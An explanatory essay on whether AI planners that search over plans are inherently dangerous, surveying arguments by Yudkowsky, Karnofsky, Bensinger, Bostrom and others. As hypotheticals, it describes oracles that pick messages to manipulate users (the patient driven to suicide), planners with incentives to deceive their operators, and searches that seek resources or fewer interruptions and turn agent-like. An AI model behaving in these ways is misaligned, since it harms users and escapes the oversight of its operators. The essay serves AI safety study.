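# Whether Optimizing over Plans Is Inherently Risky for General Agents

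## Plans, search and the criterion that ranks outcomes

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that generates possible courses of action, predicts the outcome of each and selects among them. Chess programs and satellite-navigation software do this within narrow limits, while a general planner would do it for almost any problem a person could describe. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause serious harm, have argued for well over a decade about whether a general planner would be dangerous because of how it works, regardless of who built it or what they asked it to do.

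Those who worry about optimizing over plans argue that a planner needs some rule for ranking outcomes, and that any written rule will probably omit some of the many things people care about. A strong search may then find a plan that does very well by the rule and terribly by everything the rule omits. Among those who reject this argument, some think a good enough rule is within reach, some would have planners search less hard or only give advice, and some doubt that a capable agent needs to rank plans at all.

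Different fields mean different things by planning. *Planning Algorithms* (LaValle, 2006), a textbook that spans several of these fields, covers problems ranging from moving a piano through a house without hitting anything to solving a Rubik's Cube. Here, a plan is a course of action that includes what to do under different contingencies, for example driving to the bridge and taking the tunnel if the bridge is shut. The plan's trajectory is the chain of causes and effects it would set off, from the present to the final outcome. A machine usually carries out the plan, but LaValle notes that a person can also do so, such as an investor who receives a recommended strategy.

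### The parts of a planner

A planner has four parts. A plan generator proposes candidates. A world model predicts what would follow from each. A criterion scores the predicted outcomes, and a selection rule turns the scores into a choice, most simply by taking the highest. If the planner could consider every plan, the four parts would fit into one line:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \pi)\, C(\tau)$$

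Here $\Pi$ is the set of plans, $\tau$ is a trajectory, $P(\tau \mid \pi)$ is the probability that the world model assigns to that trajectory if someone carries out plan $\pi$, and $C(\tau)$ is the criterion's score for it. The sum is the plan's expected score, and "arg max" selects the plan with the highest expected score. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of scoring 10 and a 10 per cent chance of scoring −50 has an expected score of 4, so it ranks below a plan that is certain to score 5.

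Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat arg max as the simplest model of optimization in general, which means using a function to score a space of options and choosing one that scores high. Working systems have the same structure. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes a robot planner whose options are short sequences of movements. A learned model predicts where each sequence would end, and the criterion is the distance between that end point and the goal. The robot makes only the first movement of the best sequence, then looks again and replans, which keeps prediction errors from accumulating. Much of the safety dispute is about how to design the reward function, the part that measures success at a task. Zhu takes this function as given and remarks that designing one is an engineering problem of its own.

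Many useful systems are not planners in this sense. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the word "optimizer" only for a system that internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. A chess program that explores a tree of moves is a planner, while a neural network that outputs a move directly from the board position may not be.

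*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally across a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, to environments with randomness, and to somewhat less general agents. Such agents could use their world models to search over plans, but the proof does not show that they do.

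### Searching without checking everything

No real planner evaluates the formula as it stands. Ten options at each of thirty steps make $10^{30}$ sequences, and a computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than thirty trillion years. Allowing plans to include contingencies increases the number further. Three steps with ten options each give a thousand fixed sequences, but ten million plans if the planner learns one of two things after each step and can respond to it. The best-known theoretical ideal, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, weighs every computable environment it might be in, giving more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI is uncomputable, so no program could carry it out on any machine.

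The gap between ideal and practical planning came up early in the safety debate. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange about AI that would only report its plans, Holden Karnofsky sketched a planner as a loop over all possible actions. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that Google Maps doesn't work that way, and that its designers could start from A*, a standard search method.

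To find the fastest driving route, A* keeps a list of partly built routes and, at each step, extends the one with the lowest total of travel time so far plus estimated time remaining. The estimate is called the heuristic, and one simple choice is the time needed to cover the straight-line distance at top speed. If the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates, A* finds the fastest route, often without examining most of the map. Weighted A* multiplies the heuristic by a factor above one, which usually speeds up the search but weakens the guarantee. With a factor of 1.5, the planner may return a route of up to 30 minutes when the best takes 20. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics that language models generate with proofs that those heuristics are admissible.

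Good heuristics can be hard to find even when the rules are simple. Anyone can check a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube by making the moves. Yet Yudkowsky says it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. For open-ended problems, he expects search to find at best a good answer, not the optimal one. Which answer it finds depends on both the criterion and what the search method can easily generate.

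A terrible plan with a top score does harm only if the search reaches it, and a search that begins with familiar options may stop well before then. But this dependence on the search also makes safety harder to judge, because nobody can work out from the criterion alone which plan will be chosen. The risk depends a good deal on optimization pressure, which is how strongly selection favours the highest-scoring plans. Comparing more candidates, for example, increases that pressure.

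### Medicine across a city

Suppose a hospital is running short of a medicine, and the depot that stocks it is on the other side of the city. Someone asks a planner to get the medicine there quickly. The criterion is the number of minutes until it arrives, the fewer the better. Here are five plans, with made-up figures:

| Plan | Minutes | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Van through the city centre | 34 | Ordinary traffic |
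| Van by the ring road | 29 | More fuel, a toll |
| Motorcycle courier | 22 | A fee, some extra risk to the rider |
| Van at twice the speed limit, through red lights | 17 | A serious risk of killing someone |
| False alarm that makes the police clear the main road, then the van | 12 | Panic, evacuated streets, emergency crews away from real emergencies |

A planner that considers only lawful van routes picks the ring road. If it can also consider other vehicles, it picks the courier. If it can also consider breaking traffic law, it picks the speeding van, and if the search also includes plans that work by deceiving people, it picks the false alarm. The criterion is the same in every case. Adding candidates can never lower the best available score, because the old candidates are still available, but it can easily lower the true value of the chosen plan, meaning how good its outcome is by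 the standards of the people the planner is meant to serve.

Minutes are a proxy, a criterion that only approximates true value. They work reasonably well for comparing the lawful van routes. The false alarm is an adversarial plan because it scores highly by exploiting an error in the criterion, which has no term for panic. A nine-minute drive over a bridge that collapsed last week would also be an adversarial plan if the world model still had the bridge standing.

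The obvious fix is to penalize lawbreaking. Among these five plans, any penalty above ten minutes per offence ranks the courier first again. Any remaining problem would come from the many other plans that nobody has listed and that a general planner would generate by itself.

A route finder can use the same criterion as the medicine planner, travel time, yet few people worry about it. *Transit Node Routing Reconsidered* (2013) models a road network as a graph of locations joined by weighted links, and measures a route by the sum of the weights along it. In the experiments on Western European roads that *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) surveys, the weights are travel times. Every candidate in a route finder's search space is a path along roads, so no amount of extra computing will lead it to propose a hoax call to the police.

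A general planner's search space includes anything its world model can represent, such as hoax calls. Whether it can carry out a plan it finds depends on its "affordances", the term Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) for the range of actions open to an AI system. A planner without a telephone cannot make a hoax call, but it can still recommend that someone else make one. General planners also now give up little skill for their breadth. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that general-purpose models compete with the best dedicated planning programs.

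### Tests, goals and rankings

A planner may not need to find the fastest plan. LaValle (2020) distinguishes two kinds of planning problem in *A criterion*, a page from the online edition of the textbook. In a feasibility problem, any plan that reaches a goal state will do, however inefficient. In an optimality problem, the plan must also perform best by some carefully specified measure. Most of the textbook is about feasibility, partly because even formulating the right measure is hard in many applications. There may also be no practical algorithm for finding the best plan, and feasibility algorithms often produce plans that are close to the best anyway. Optimization comes up more where outcomes are uncertain and the planner must weigh one set of chances against another. Bengio and colleagues likewise observe that an agent rarely needs the best plan, since several will be good enough.

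In the medicine example, the test "arrives within 30 minutes" passes four of the five plans, including both of the appalling ones. If the generator begins with ordinary drives, the planner accepts the ring road route and no one is harmed. If it begins with stranger plans, the test will not rule out the false alarm. A test removes the pressure to find the fastest plan, but the outcome then depends heavily on the order in which plans are generated.

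Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, worked out how much about an agent's preferences follows from its goals. On their definition a condition $\gamma$ is a goal if outcomes that satisfy it are at least as good as outcomes that do not, all else being equal:

$$(\gamma, \beta) \succeq (\neg\gamma, \beta) \quad \text{for every } \beta$$

where $\beta$ stands for the rest of the outcome, the comparison applies wherever both outcomes are possible, and $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". The proviso matters. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are and whether it slipped on a peel along the way, and many of them are worse than many outcomes without bananas. Reaching a goal can therefore leave the agent worse off, because of whatever comes along with it. Subgoals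 have the same defect, since a step towards a perfectly good goal may have undesirable side effects.

A set of goals only partially ranks plans. Where outcomes are certain, one plan ranks at least as high as another only if it achieves every goal that the other achieves and leaves the rest of the world the same. In the medicine case, that condition almost never holds. The courier and the false alarm both meet the 30-minute goal, but they leave the city in very different states, so the goal alone does not rank them. Wellman and Doyle conclude that, to get a single rational choice in every case, a designer must also specify how strongly the agent prefers one goal to another and how goals interact. They would still keep goals, because goals narrow the search and make it easy to check when to stop.

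### What follows from needing a criterion

Take the criterion away altogether and the formula has nothing to maximize. The generator still produces plans and the world model still makes predictions, but the selection rule has no basis for returning the courier rather than the false alarm, or either of them rather than a plan to do nothing. It could choose at random or return whatever came first, and then the predictions would have made no difference. (A pass-or-fail test counts as a criterion with two scores.)

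The claim that a planner needs a criterion is close to true by definition, but it doesn't show that the criterion must cover nearly everything people care about. A route finder's criterion reflects no human value except a preference for short journeys. The stronger claim follows only if the planner's space contains plans that differ in the other things people care about, the search reaches such plans, and some of the bad ones score well. All three conditions hold in the medicine example once the false alarm is a candidate. Whether they hold for the planners people will build depends on those planners.

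So there are three claims to keep apart:

1. A planner needs some criterion.
2. A planner needs a complete criterion, one that captures nearly everything people care about.
3. This need makes optimization over plans dangerous.

A person can consistently accept that a planner needs some criterion without accepting any stronger claim. Another might agree that a general planner needs a complete criterion but deny the danger, arguing that a machine can learn one. Even a complete criterion would not guarantee safety, because the world model can be at fault, as it is in the case of the collapsed bridge.

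"Inherently risky" is also ambiguous. It could mean that optimizing over plans is always dangerous, even with a perfect criterion. Route finders are a counterexample to that claim unless it is restricted to general planners.

A weaker claim is that optimization is dangerous whenever the criterion is imperfect. Bengio and colleagues come close to this claim when they warn that the computing power available for planning could amplify a small ambiguity in people's safety instructions. If nobody can ever write down or learn a perfect criterion, the weaker claim has much the same practical implications as the claim that optimization is always dangerous. But much then depends on how large an imperfection must be to make optimization dangerous, and there are now theorems on that question.

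The phrase could also mean dangerous by default, unless someone takes steps to prevent it. In its technical research agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects that smarter-than-human systems would by default have incentives to manipulate and deceive their operators, and that designers would have to take special care to avert those incentives. One safe general planner would refute the claim that such planners are dangerous in every case, but not the claim that they are dangerous by default. Refuting the claim about defaults would require general planners that are safe even though nobody tried to make them so.

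## The case that searching over plans is dangerous in itself

The most pessimistic view in the dispute is that a strong search over plans is dangerous whether the planner carries out the plan itself or hands it to a person. On this view, the planner needs no desires of its own to cause a disaster, and the best-known illustration is a machine with no mind.

### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user chooses heads and tosses a coin, it lands heads. The user can also grade outcomes by giving each its own probability of a reset. With a 99 per cent chance of a reset after heads and 1 per cent after tails, the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the probability that a future $\omega$ is the one that lasts is

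$$P'(\omega) \propto P(\omega)\,\bigl(1 - r(\omega)\bigr)$$

where $P(\omega)$ is its probability without the device, $r(\omega)$ is the probability that it triggers a reset, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to".

In the story, a fire has trapped the user's elderly mother, and the user is in a wheelchair and cannot reach her. The device does not accept English, so the user shows it a photograph of the mother and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The device has a Regret Button for emergencies and almost always resets any future in which the user presses it, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can. The device treats the user, who is unable to object, as if they had no objection. The button resembles a common idea for keeping AI safe, which is to reward the AI for human approval.

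If the user forbids explosions, the mother may instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Forbidding falls as well would not be enough, because the user also cares whether she is burned or traumatized, whether anyone else dies in the rescue, and whether the family dog survives. Each prohibition blocks one bad route that somebody foresaw, and a complete set would amount to a list of the user's verdicts on every possible future. Yudkowsky accepts that those verdicts have a finite description but doubts that it is short, and concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

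The wish sounds safe because people don't consider plans they would find appalling. Yudkowsky compares this to a mistake made by some early biologists, who expected selection for small populations to make animals breed less. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about how much information it takes to describe human values, not about what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could understand. Such an AI might predict perfectly well that people would hate the explosion, but that knowledge would be in its world model, and the essay is about what the criterion has to include. A language model that can explain why nobody should blow up the building is therefore not a counterexample.

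The story assumes that the wish rewards extreme outcomes strongly enough to outweigh their improbability. The device starts from the ordinary probabilities of events, so likely routes have an advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that a fire crew carries the mother 30 metres from the centre, and a 1 in a million chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. If the user asks only that she be outside within ten minutes, the rescue is 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. If instead every further ten metres makes a future ten times as likely to last, the extra 70 metres give the explosion a factor of ten million over the rescue, making it 100 times as likely. Neither wish mentions keeping her alive, and the results differ because the second rewards distance strongly enough to offset the explosion's low probability.

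Yudkowsky allows for something like this by exempting genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from his warning, so his conclusion about safe wishes is about strong optimization.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's story contains most of a more general argument, which later writers have extended. It goes roughly like this:

1. The space of plans open to a general planner is vast, and it contains many ways of reaching a goal by terrible means.
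2. Any criterion that people can write down, or train into a planner, omits some things they care about.
3. Strong selection by such a criterion finds plans that sacrifice what it omits.
4. A plan powerful enough for a very hard task affects nearly everything people care about.
5. Therefore, a strong search for a plan that achieves a very hard task will probably return one that would be disastrous if anyone carried it out.

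Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably kill everyone. His argument also uses numbered premises, but most of them concern what AI systems will value and how ready people will be, while the argument above is only about plans.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows danger only where the criterion for choosing plans is incomplete. Yudkowsky says that a genie sharing all of the user's standards would be safe, and that the user wouldn't need to make a wish.

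### Danger without an agent

The conclusion is not about a machine that acts. Raemon (2022) defends this feature of the argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, through a lightly fictionalized conversation with John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Wentworth's character asks the reader to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. He says most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and "consequentialism", which here means choosing actions for their results, not the ethical theory. Most also acquire resources in ways that are bad for people, he argues, because specifying human values takes far more information than specifying the pursuit of a goal.

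A planning oracle, which only reports its plan, would have to pick from the same list of plans as an AI that acts. Yudkowsky made a related point about such planners in his reply to Karnofsky. In the dialogue, Wentworth says the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", and that people wrongly locate it in the AI that decides and acts.

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) goes further and drops the search as well. It describes a language model that only predicts text. The model has no wants and no memory, and each step of its output takes the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that would query the model for ideas, query it again for code to carry out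 each idea, and then run all the code. The program is a crude agent, and the model wrote it because it was a good answer to the question, not because of a hidden motive.

In one ending the owner reads the program and doesn't run it. In the other, the program spawns more programs, which improve on one another until they can kill everyone. According to Veedrac, the danger is that being very good at general tasks "makes dangerous things accessible". If that is right, banning explicit search inside the model would not help much, since a good enough text predictor could propose the same program.

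The first half of Veedrac's story is easy to believe, but the catastrophe depends on a long chain of successful improvements that Veedrac imagines but does not try to demonstrate. In the version where people die, an agent is running by the end. Bensinger called it a misconception that AGI is dangerous because of something murky about agents. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that agents which try to achieve goals are the core of the worry. Veedrac's story is compatible with Ngo's objection, because it shows how an agent could come from a system that isn't one. In the story, a person still has a real chance to stop it.

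### A vast space of plans

The space of plans is vast, and Nate Soares of MIRI, commenting on Raemon's dialogue, argues that its size affects the form a plan can take. A complete plan for a programme of biology experiments would be too long to write down, because it would have to say what to do after every possible result, including how to revise the underlying theory. A usable plan has to be compressed, and the natural way to compress it is to include a reasoner and tell it to "do some science and digest the actual results".

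Soares therefore expects a planning oracle asked for something very hard to do one of four things: find no plan, run out of time or memory, return a plan that involves running a reasoner, or request a stream of observations and output one hard-to-understand action at a time. The first two are useless. In the other two, people still have to ensure that whatever does the reasoning has the right aims, and calling the system an oracle doesn't help them do that.

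Chess gives some idea of how fast contingencies build up. Another commenter, Martin Randall, used records of past games to follow the most likely replies in one opening through six moves, and estimated that the whole sequence would occur only about 20 per cent of the time. Still, Soares accepted that some chess plans could be compressed without a full reasoner. He also made a large concession about curing cancer, the dialogue's own example. He said it was not obvious that a cure needs a full reasoner, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

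Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued in the same discussion that even if most plans that work are bad, the rarity of good ones is not in itself much of an obstacle to finding them. Picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits of information (yes-or-no answers) if one in a hundred is good, and only about 33 if one in ten billion is. A model trained to imitate human judgments could supply those bits. Oliver Habryka objected that if a person needs ten hours to judge each plan and one in a hundred million is good, the first good example will take around 100,000 years to find. Steinhardt answered that people can also say which of two bad plans is better, so a planner can learn long before it produces a good one. Researchers had used such comparisons to train an AI to do a backflip. Steinhardt did think the true requirement was probably much higher than 33 bits, and gave even odds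 that it was between 1,000 and 100,000.

A commenter called JBlack pointed to errors in the judging, which ranking does not remove. Suppose there are $10^{50}$ harmful plans for every good one, and the judge mistakes a harmful plan for a good one once in a million times. Then, for every good plan, $10^{44}$ harmful plans get past the judge. Steinhardt suggested combining several checks, and JBlack replied that the checks would not fail independently. The arithmetic assumes that the planner encounters good and harmful plans in proportion to their numbers, which a critic can deny while accepting that the space of plans is vast.

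### What the criterion omits

Hard scientific problems make it difficult to avoid an incomplete criterion, because nobody knows the steps in advance. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, discuss tasks on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. People can describe success at such a task only by its outcome. An AI that can do the task must cope with obstacles that no one foresaw, and what makes a new strategy good is that it still leads to the outcome. Barnett and Gillen infer that the AI will be approximately consequentialist. On their definition, once the later state of the world is known, the actions that led there give no further information about whether the goal was met:

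$$P(G \mid S, A) = P(G \mid S)$$

where $G$ is success, $S$ is the later state and $A$ is the earlier actions.

Their example of a success condition for cancer is a treatment that removes all the cancer cells from a patient's body without damaging other cells or otherwise harming the patient. This description is careful, but it leaves out everything outside that one patient's body, including the people on whom the treatment was tested.

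But someone who has to specify an outcome can specify other things too. Barnett and Gillen themselves list constraints that are not consequentialist, such as always acting kindly or following a set procedure, and they say a safe system is possible in principle but unlikely with current training methods. A critic who rejects the claim about omissions must hold that a planner can learn an adequate criterion, or that a modest set of constraints covers whatever matters for the task.

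### When selection sacrifices what is missing

Leaving something out of a planner's criterion does no harm by itself. The medicine planner's criterion leaves out the colour of the van, but a search for the fastest delivery won't change the colour because doing so saves no time. The search sacrifices something only if giving it up improves the score. A critic could therefore accept that every criterion is incomplete and still deny that the missing items conflict with the goal.

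The usual reply is that nearly every plan for achieving a very ambitious goal conflicts with human interests. Bensinger, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), argues that a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats. Human bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are potential threats because they might build a rival AI. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, and this argument applies it to plans instead of agents.

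But a plan can acquire resources without hurting anyone, for example by renting a laboratory. Bensinger acknowledges that the argument needs a "catastrophic" form of instrumental convergence, in which a wide variety of goals favour killing everyone if the opportunity arises.

Whether the opportunity arises depends partly on what the planner can do. A commenter called tailcalled compares two ways of tackling cancer. If the planner outputs a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, it could in theory specify tiny robots that seize power and then do the research, but that mixture would be extraordinarily complicated compared with an ordinary drug. If it outputs a computer program that runs on a server, the program needs considerable power over the outside world just to reach a patient, so seizing more is a much smaller further step. The comparison shows that a hard goal need not require a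 plan that affects everything, but it is less reassuring because tailcalled expects economic pressure towards the more general kind of system. Ngo raised a similar point in the dialogue, asking why curing cancer should be dangerous when winning at chess is not.

### A plan drawn at random

Bensinger makes the boldest claim about plans themselves. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all writable plans, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer). Pressing a button to execute that plan, Bensinger claims, would very probably kill everyone. Bensinger allows that some successful plans are safe, but says that the vast majority are not.

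The words "weighted by length" matter because, with infinitely many plans, "most" has no meaning until someone says how much each plan counts. One standard choice is to halve a plan's weight for each extra binary digit. A 1,000-digit program that launches an unlimited search for anything that produces an emulation then has $2^{999{,}000}$ times the weight of a million-digit laboratory protocol for producing one step by step. The program is also much more likely to be lethal, because it doesn't specify how to proceed or limit what to use. There may be a huge number of working protocols, which would make up some of the difference, but nobody has counted them. Someone replying to Bensinger has questioned whether lethal plans would dominate even under this weighting.

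Real planners use other weightings. A model trained on human writing gives laboratory protocols far more weight than their length alone would give them, because people write them. Quintin Pope, a critic of Bensinger's argument, points out that any process for generating plans counts as random sampling under some weighting, so calling a process random sampling doesn't show that it is dangerous. Bensinger would also have to show that the weighting produced by training differs from the human one in a dangerous way. Pope thinks that training on human data makes a network's tendencies at least somewhat human.

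Bensinger argues that current machine learning will yield things more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He explains there that people trust everyday plans because the plans are weak or because human brains produced them, whereas AI systems lack the shared features of human minds and won't stay weak. Another commenter suggested resting the argument on that difference and dropping the comparison to random plans. This version is more plausible, but it is a claim about how particular systems generate plans rather than about plans in general, and it can be tested by experiment.

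Something does survive without the random draw, and a little probability theory shows what. Divide a generator's plans into bad and acceptable ones, and select for success alone:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{W_{\text{bad}}}{W_{\text{acc}}} \times \frac{s_{\text{bad}}}{s_{\text{acc}}}$$

Here $W$ is the total weight the generator gives to each kind of plan, and $s$ is the average chance that a plan of that kind succeeds. Because $s$ cannot exceed 1, selection can multiply the odds of a bad plan by at most $1/s_{\text{acc}}$.

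Suppose the generator produces one bad plan for every million acceptable ones. If acceptable plans succeed one time in five, the odds of getting a bad plan are at most five in a million. If they succeed only one time in a billion, the odds could be as high as a thousand to one in favour of a bad plan. A careful, humanlike generator is therefore good protection on tasks that acceptable plans often achieve, but may be very little protection on tasks they almost never achieve.

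## The case for planners that only report their plans

One response to the worry about strong search is to give the planner no means of acting. People read each plan and decide what to do with it, so a bad plan does no harm unless someone carries it out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this design in a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part.

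### An AI like Google Maps

Karnofsky's example of a planner that only reports its plans is Google Maps. The software scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky sees no reason for such software to trick anyone.

Karnofsky calls a planner that only reports its plans a tool and contrasts it with an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the main alternatives. Karnofsky thinks programmers can nearly always choose which of these final steps a program takes. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with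 their scores.

In the 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky had written the idea out as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program:

1. Turn the user's request into a function that scores outcomes.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from the data.
3. Score the outcome, and remember the action if it beats the best so far.
4. When no actions are left, report the winner part by part, with predictions for different times and different assumptions.

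Given the five medicine plans, this program would start with the 34-minute drive, replace it with the ring road, then the courier, then the speeding van, and finally settle on the false alarm. Its criterion is as bad as before, so all the protection comes from the fourth step, in which the program reports the plan instead of carrying it out. The report would mention the panic and the diverted emergency crews, and the user would presumably ask for a different plan.

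Karnofsky accepts that a tool could misunderstand a request and rank the wrong action first. He argues that it would have no reason to deceive, because it maximizes a score only when choosing an action, not when displaying that action. He says that describing such a program as wanting something is a category error.

Karnofsky also answers two objections. The first is that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He proposes that it work from the data it has and, if it needs more, explain what to collect and why. People could stop reviewing a kind of request once experience showed it was safe. The second objection is that powerful AI will come from programs that rewrite themselves, and that these will be agents. He replies that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield another tool. He is less sure of the underlying assumption that intelligence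 involves listing and scoring actions as separate steps before carrying any out.

### Four unexplained parts

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky says that a planning oracle is not obviously the best design, though he does not say it is bound to fail. He also says that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because the two would have similar internals.

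Karnofsky's loop checks every action, but no actual planner can, so the quality of a planner's search matters a great deal. Karnofsky imagined human-quality prediction running on superior hardware. Yudkowsky objects that speeding up a human brain's native planning would never produce 20-move solutions to the Rubik's Cube. People found those only by studying the puzzle's structure and writing programs to exploit it. Unlike Google Maps, a planner meant to outdo humanity on such problems must be able to do original research and write its own code.

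Yudkowsky then lists four parts of the design that he calls "magical", meaning only that nobody has said how they work: the understanding of what the user wants, the world model, the search that skips most of the options, and the explanation to the user. An agent would also need the first three. The explanation matters most here because Karnofsky's protection depends on it.

A good explanation may not exist in a form people can use. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If an oracle names a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. (Software such as AlphaFold has since made protein folding much easier to predict, but a protein can fold correctly and still harm the patient.)

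The obvious remedy of rewarding the planner for plans that people understand creates new ways to go wrong, because the planner would then choose what to tell people according to the effect on them. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that death is certain and close, and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

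How an oracle fails depends on what its criterion rewards. An oracle that scores its answers by how good the result is may tell a useful lie, and one that scores them by the user's happiness has a reason to talk the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky doesn't think any particular failure is certain, but he argues that the phrase "just make suggestions" doesn't yet specify a design.

### Scoring plans or scoring messages

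One participant in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* responds to the patient example. A tool would find its answer in one process and present it in another, so nothing would select the presentation for its effect on the reader. But the writer concedes that the more narrowly we define a tool, the less confident we can be that most powerful AIs will be tools.

The difference can be written in two lines. A planner could choose a plan $\pi$ by what would happen if someone carried it out, or choose a message $m$ by what would happen after the user read it:

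$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[\,C \mid \text{someone carries out } \pi\,]$$

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m} \; \mathbb{E}[\,C \mid \text{the user reads } m\,]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is the expected score. Suppose one user in a thousand would go ahead with the false alarm after reading an honest description of it, but nine in ten would after reading only "report the suspicious package on the main road". A planner that scores plans gives the false alarm the same score with either message, because it takes 12 minutes however anyone describes it. A planner that scores messages rates the misleading message much better than the honest one. Karnofsky's pseudocode scores plans, so the patient example does not apply to it as written.

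A planner that only reports its plans still has to decide what to display. In the comments, Karnofsky made the proposal more precise by imagining a practical version of AIXI. The program would compute its best policy and print it by a fixed method. It would also answer questions such as "What will be its effect on this?" by a fixed method that doesn't maximize anything. People would examine the answers, adjust the criterion until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means.

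Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not do this. Its goals are about its own sensory data, and nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. Its predictions come from a vast mixture of programs that may represent the world in ways no person could read. Karnofsky answered that he was using AIXI only to make the discussion precise.

Yudkowsky's objection to the word "effect" applies to other designs too. Every action has too many consequences for a report to list. Suppose a plan to free up computer storage works by overwriting everyone's music. If the software has no information that people value music, its report may leave out the loss. A planner therefore needs some account of what people care about even to write a useful report.

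But that account can be much cruder than a complete criterion. To warn someone about deaths, broken laws and destroyed property, a planner doesn't need a rule for how many broken laws are as bad as one death. The user can weigh the harms and ask further questions. The real difficulty is harms that nobody thought to list, and the planner is more likely to propose plans that cause them as its search widens.

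Karnofsky also argued that developers have often found ways to make software's recommendations understandable to people. Google Maps works nothing like a driver's mind, for example, but its map shows people what it recommends and roughly why. Yudkowsky countered with the algorithm that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to explain its recommendations. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing what it was doing, but neither had checked. Yudkowsky's own plans for safe AI included keeping parts of it understandable to its programmers, a task he guessed might be 30 per cent of the total trouble.

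Some readers objected that Karnofsky had proposed a whole family of designs, and that Yudkowsky had found danger only in the few that do original research. To refute the proposal, they said, he would have to show that even Google Maps is an agent, which it plainly isn't. They are right about route finders, but Karnofsky was recommending tools with general intelligence, and the good record of narrow tools is weak evidence about those. Yudkowsky's argument would be enough if every tool powerful enough to be worth building belonged to the dangerous subset.

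### Searches that manage themselves

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified two places where a powerful tool could go wrong. One is the solution its search returns, which might meet the stated criterion in a radically unintended way. This is the familiar problem of adversarial plans, and a reviewer might catch such a plan.

The other danger arises during the search, before there is a plan to review. In a sophisticated search, the software has to choose where to look first, what data to gather and how to divide up the computing time. If it plans these choices intelligently, it may work out that more computing power or fewer interruptions would help, and begin to behave like an agent whose goal is the search itself.

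Bostrom remarks that software finds such creative plans only when its abilities are high enough. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes the converse claim that a sufficiently capable tool must find them. Still, software may find a plan that it can't carry out. A search that allocates its own memory on a sealed computer can do little more than waste that memory. Bostrom's second danger requires the search to have some route to the outside world, such as a network connection, which people can withhold, or a flaw in the software that contains it, which they may not know about.

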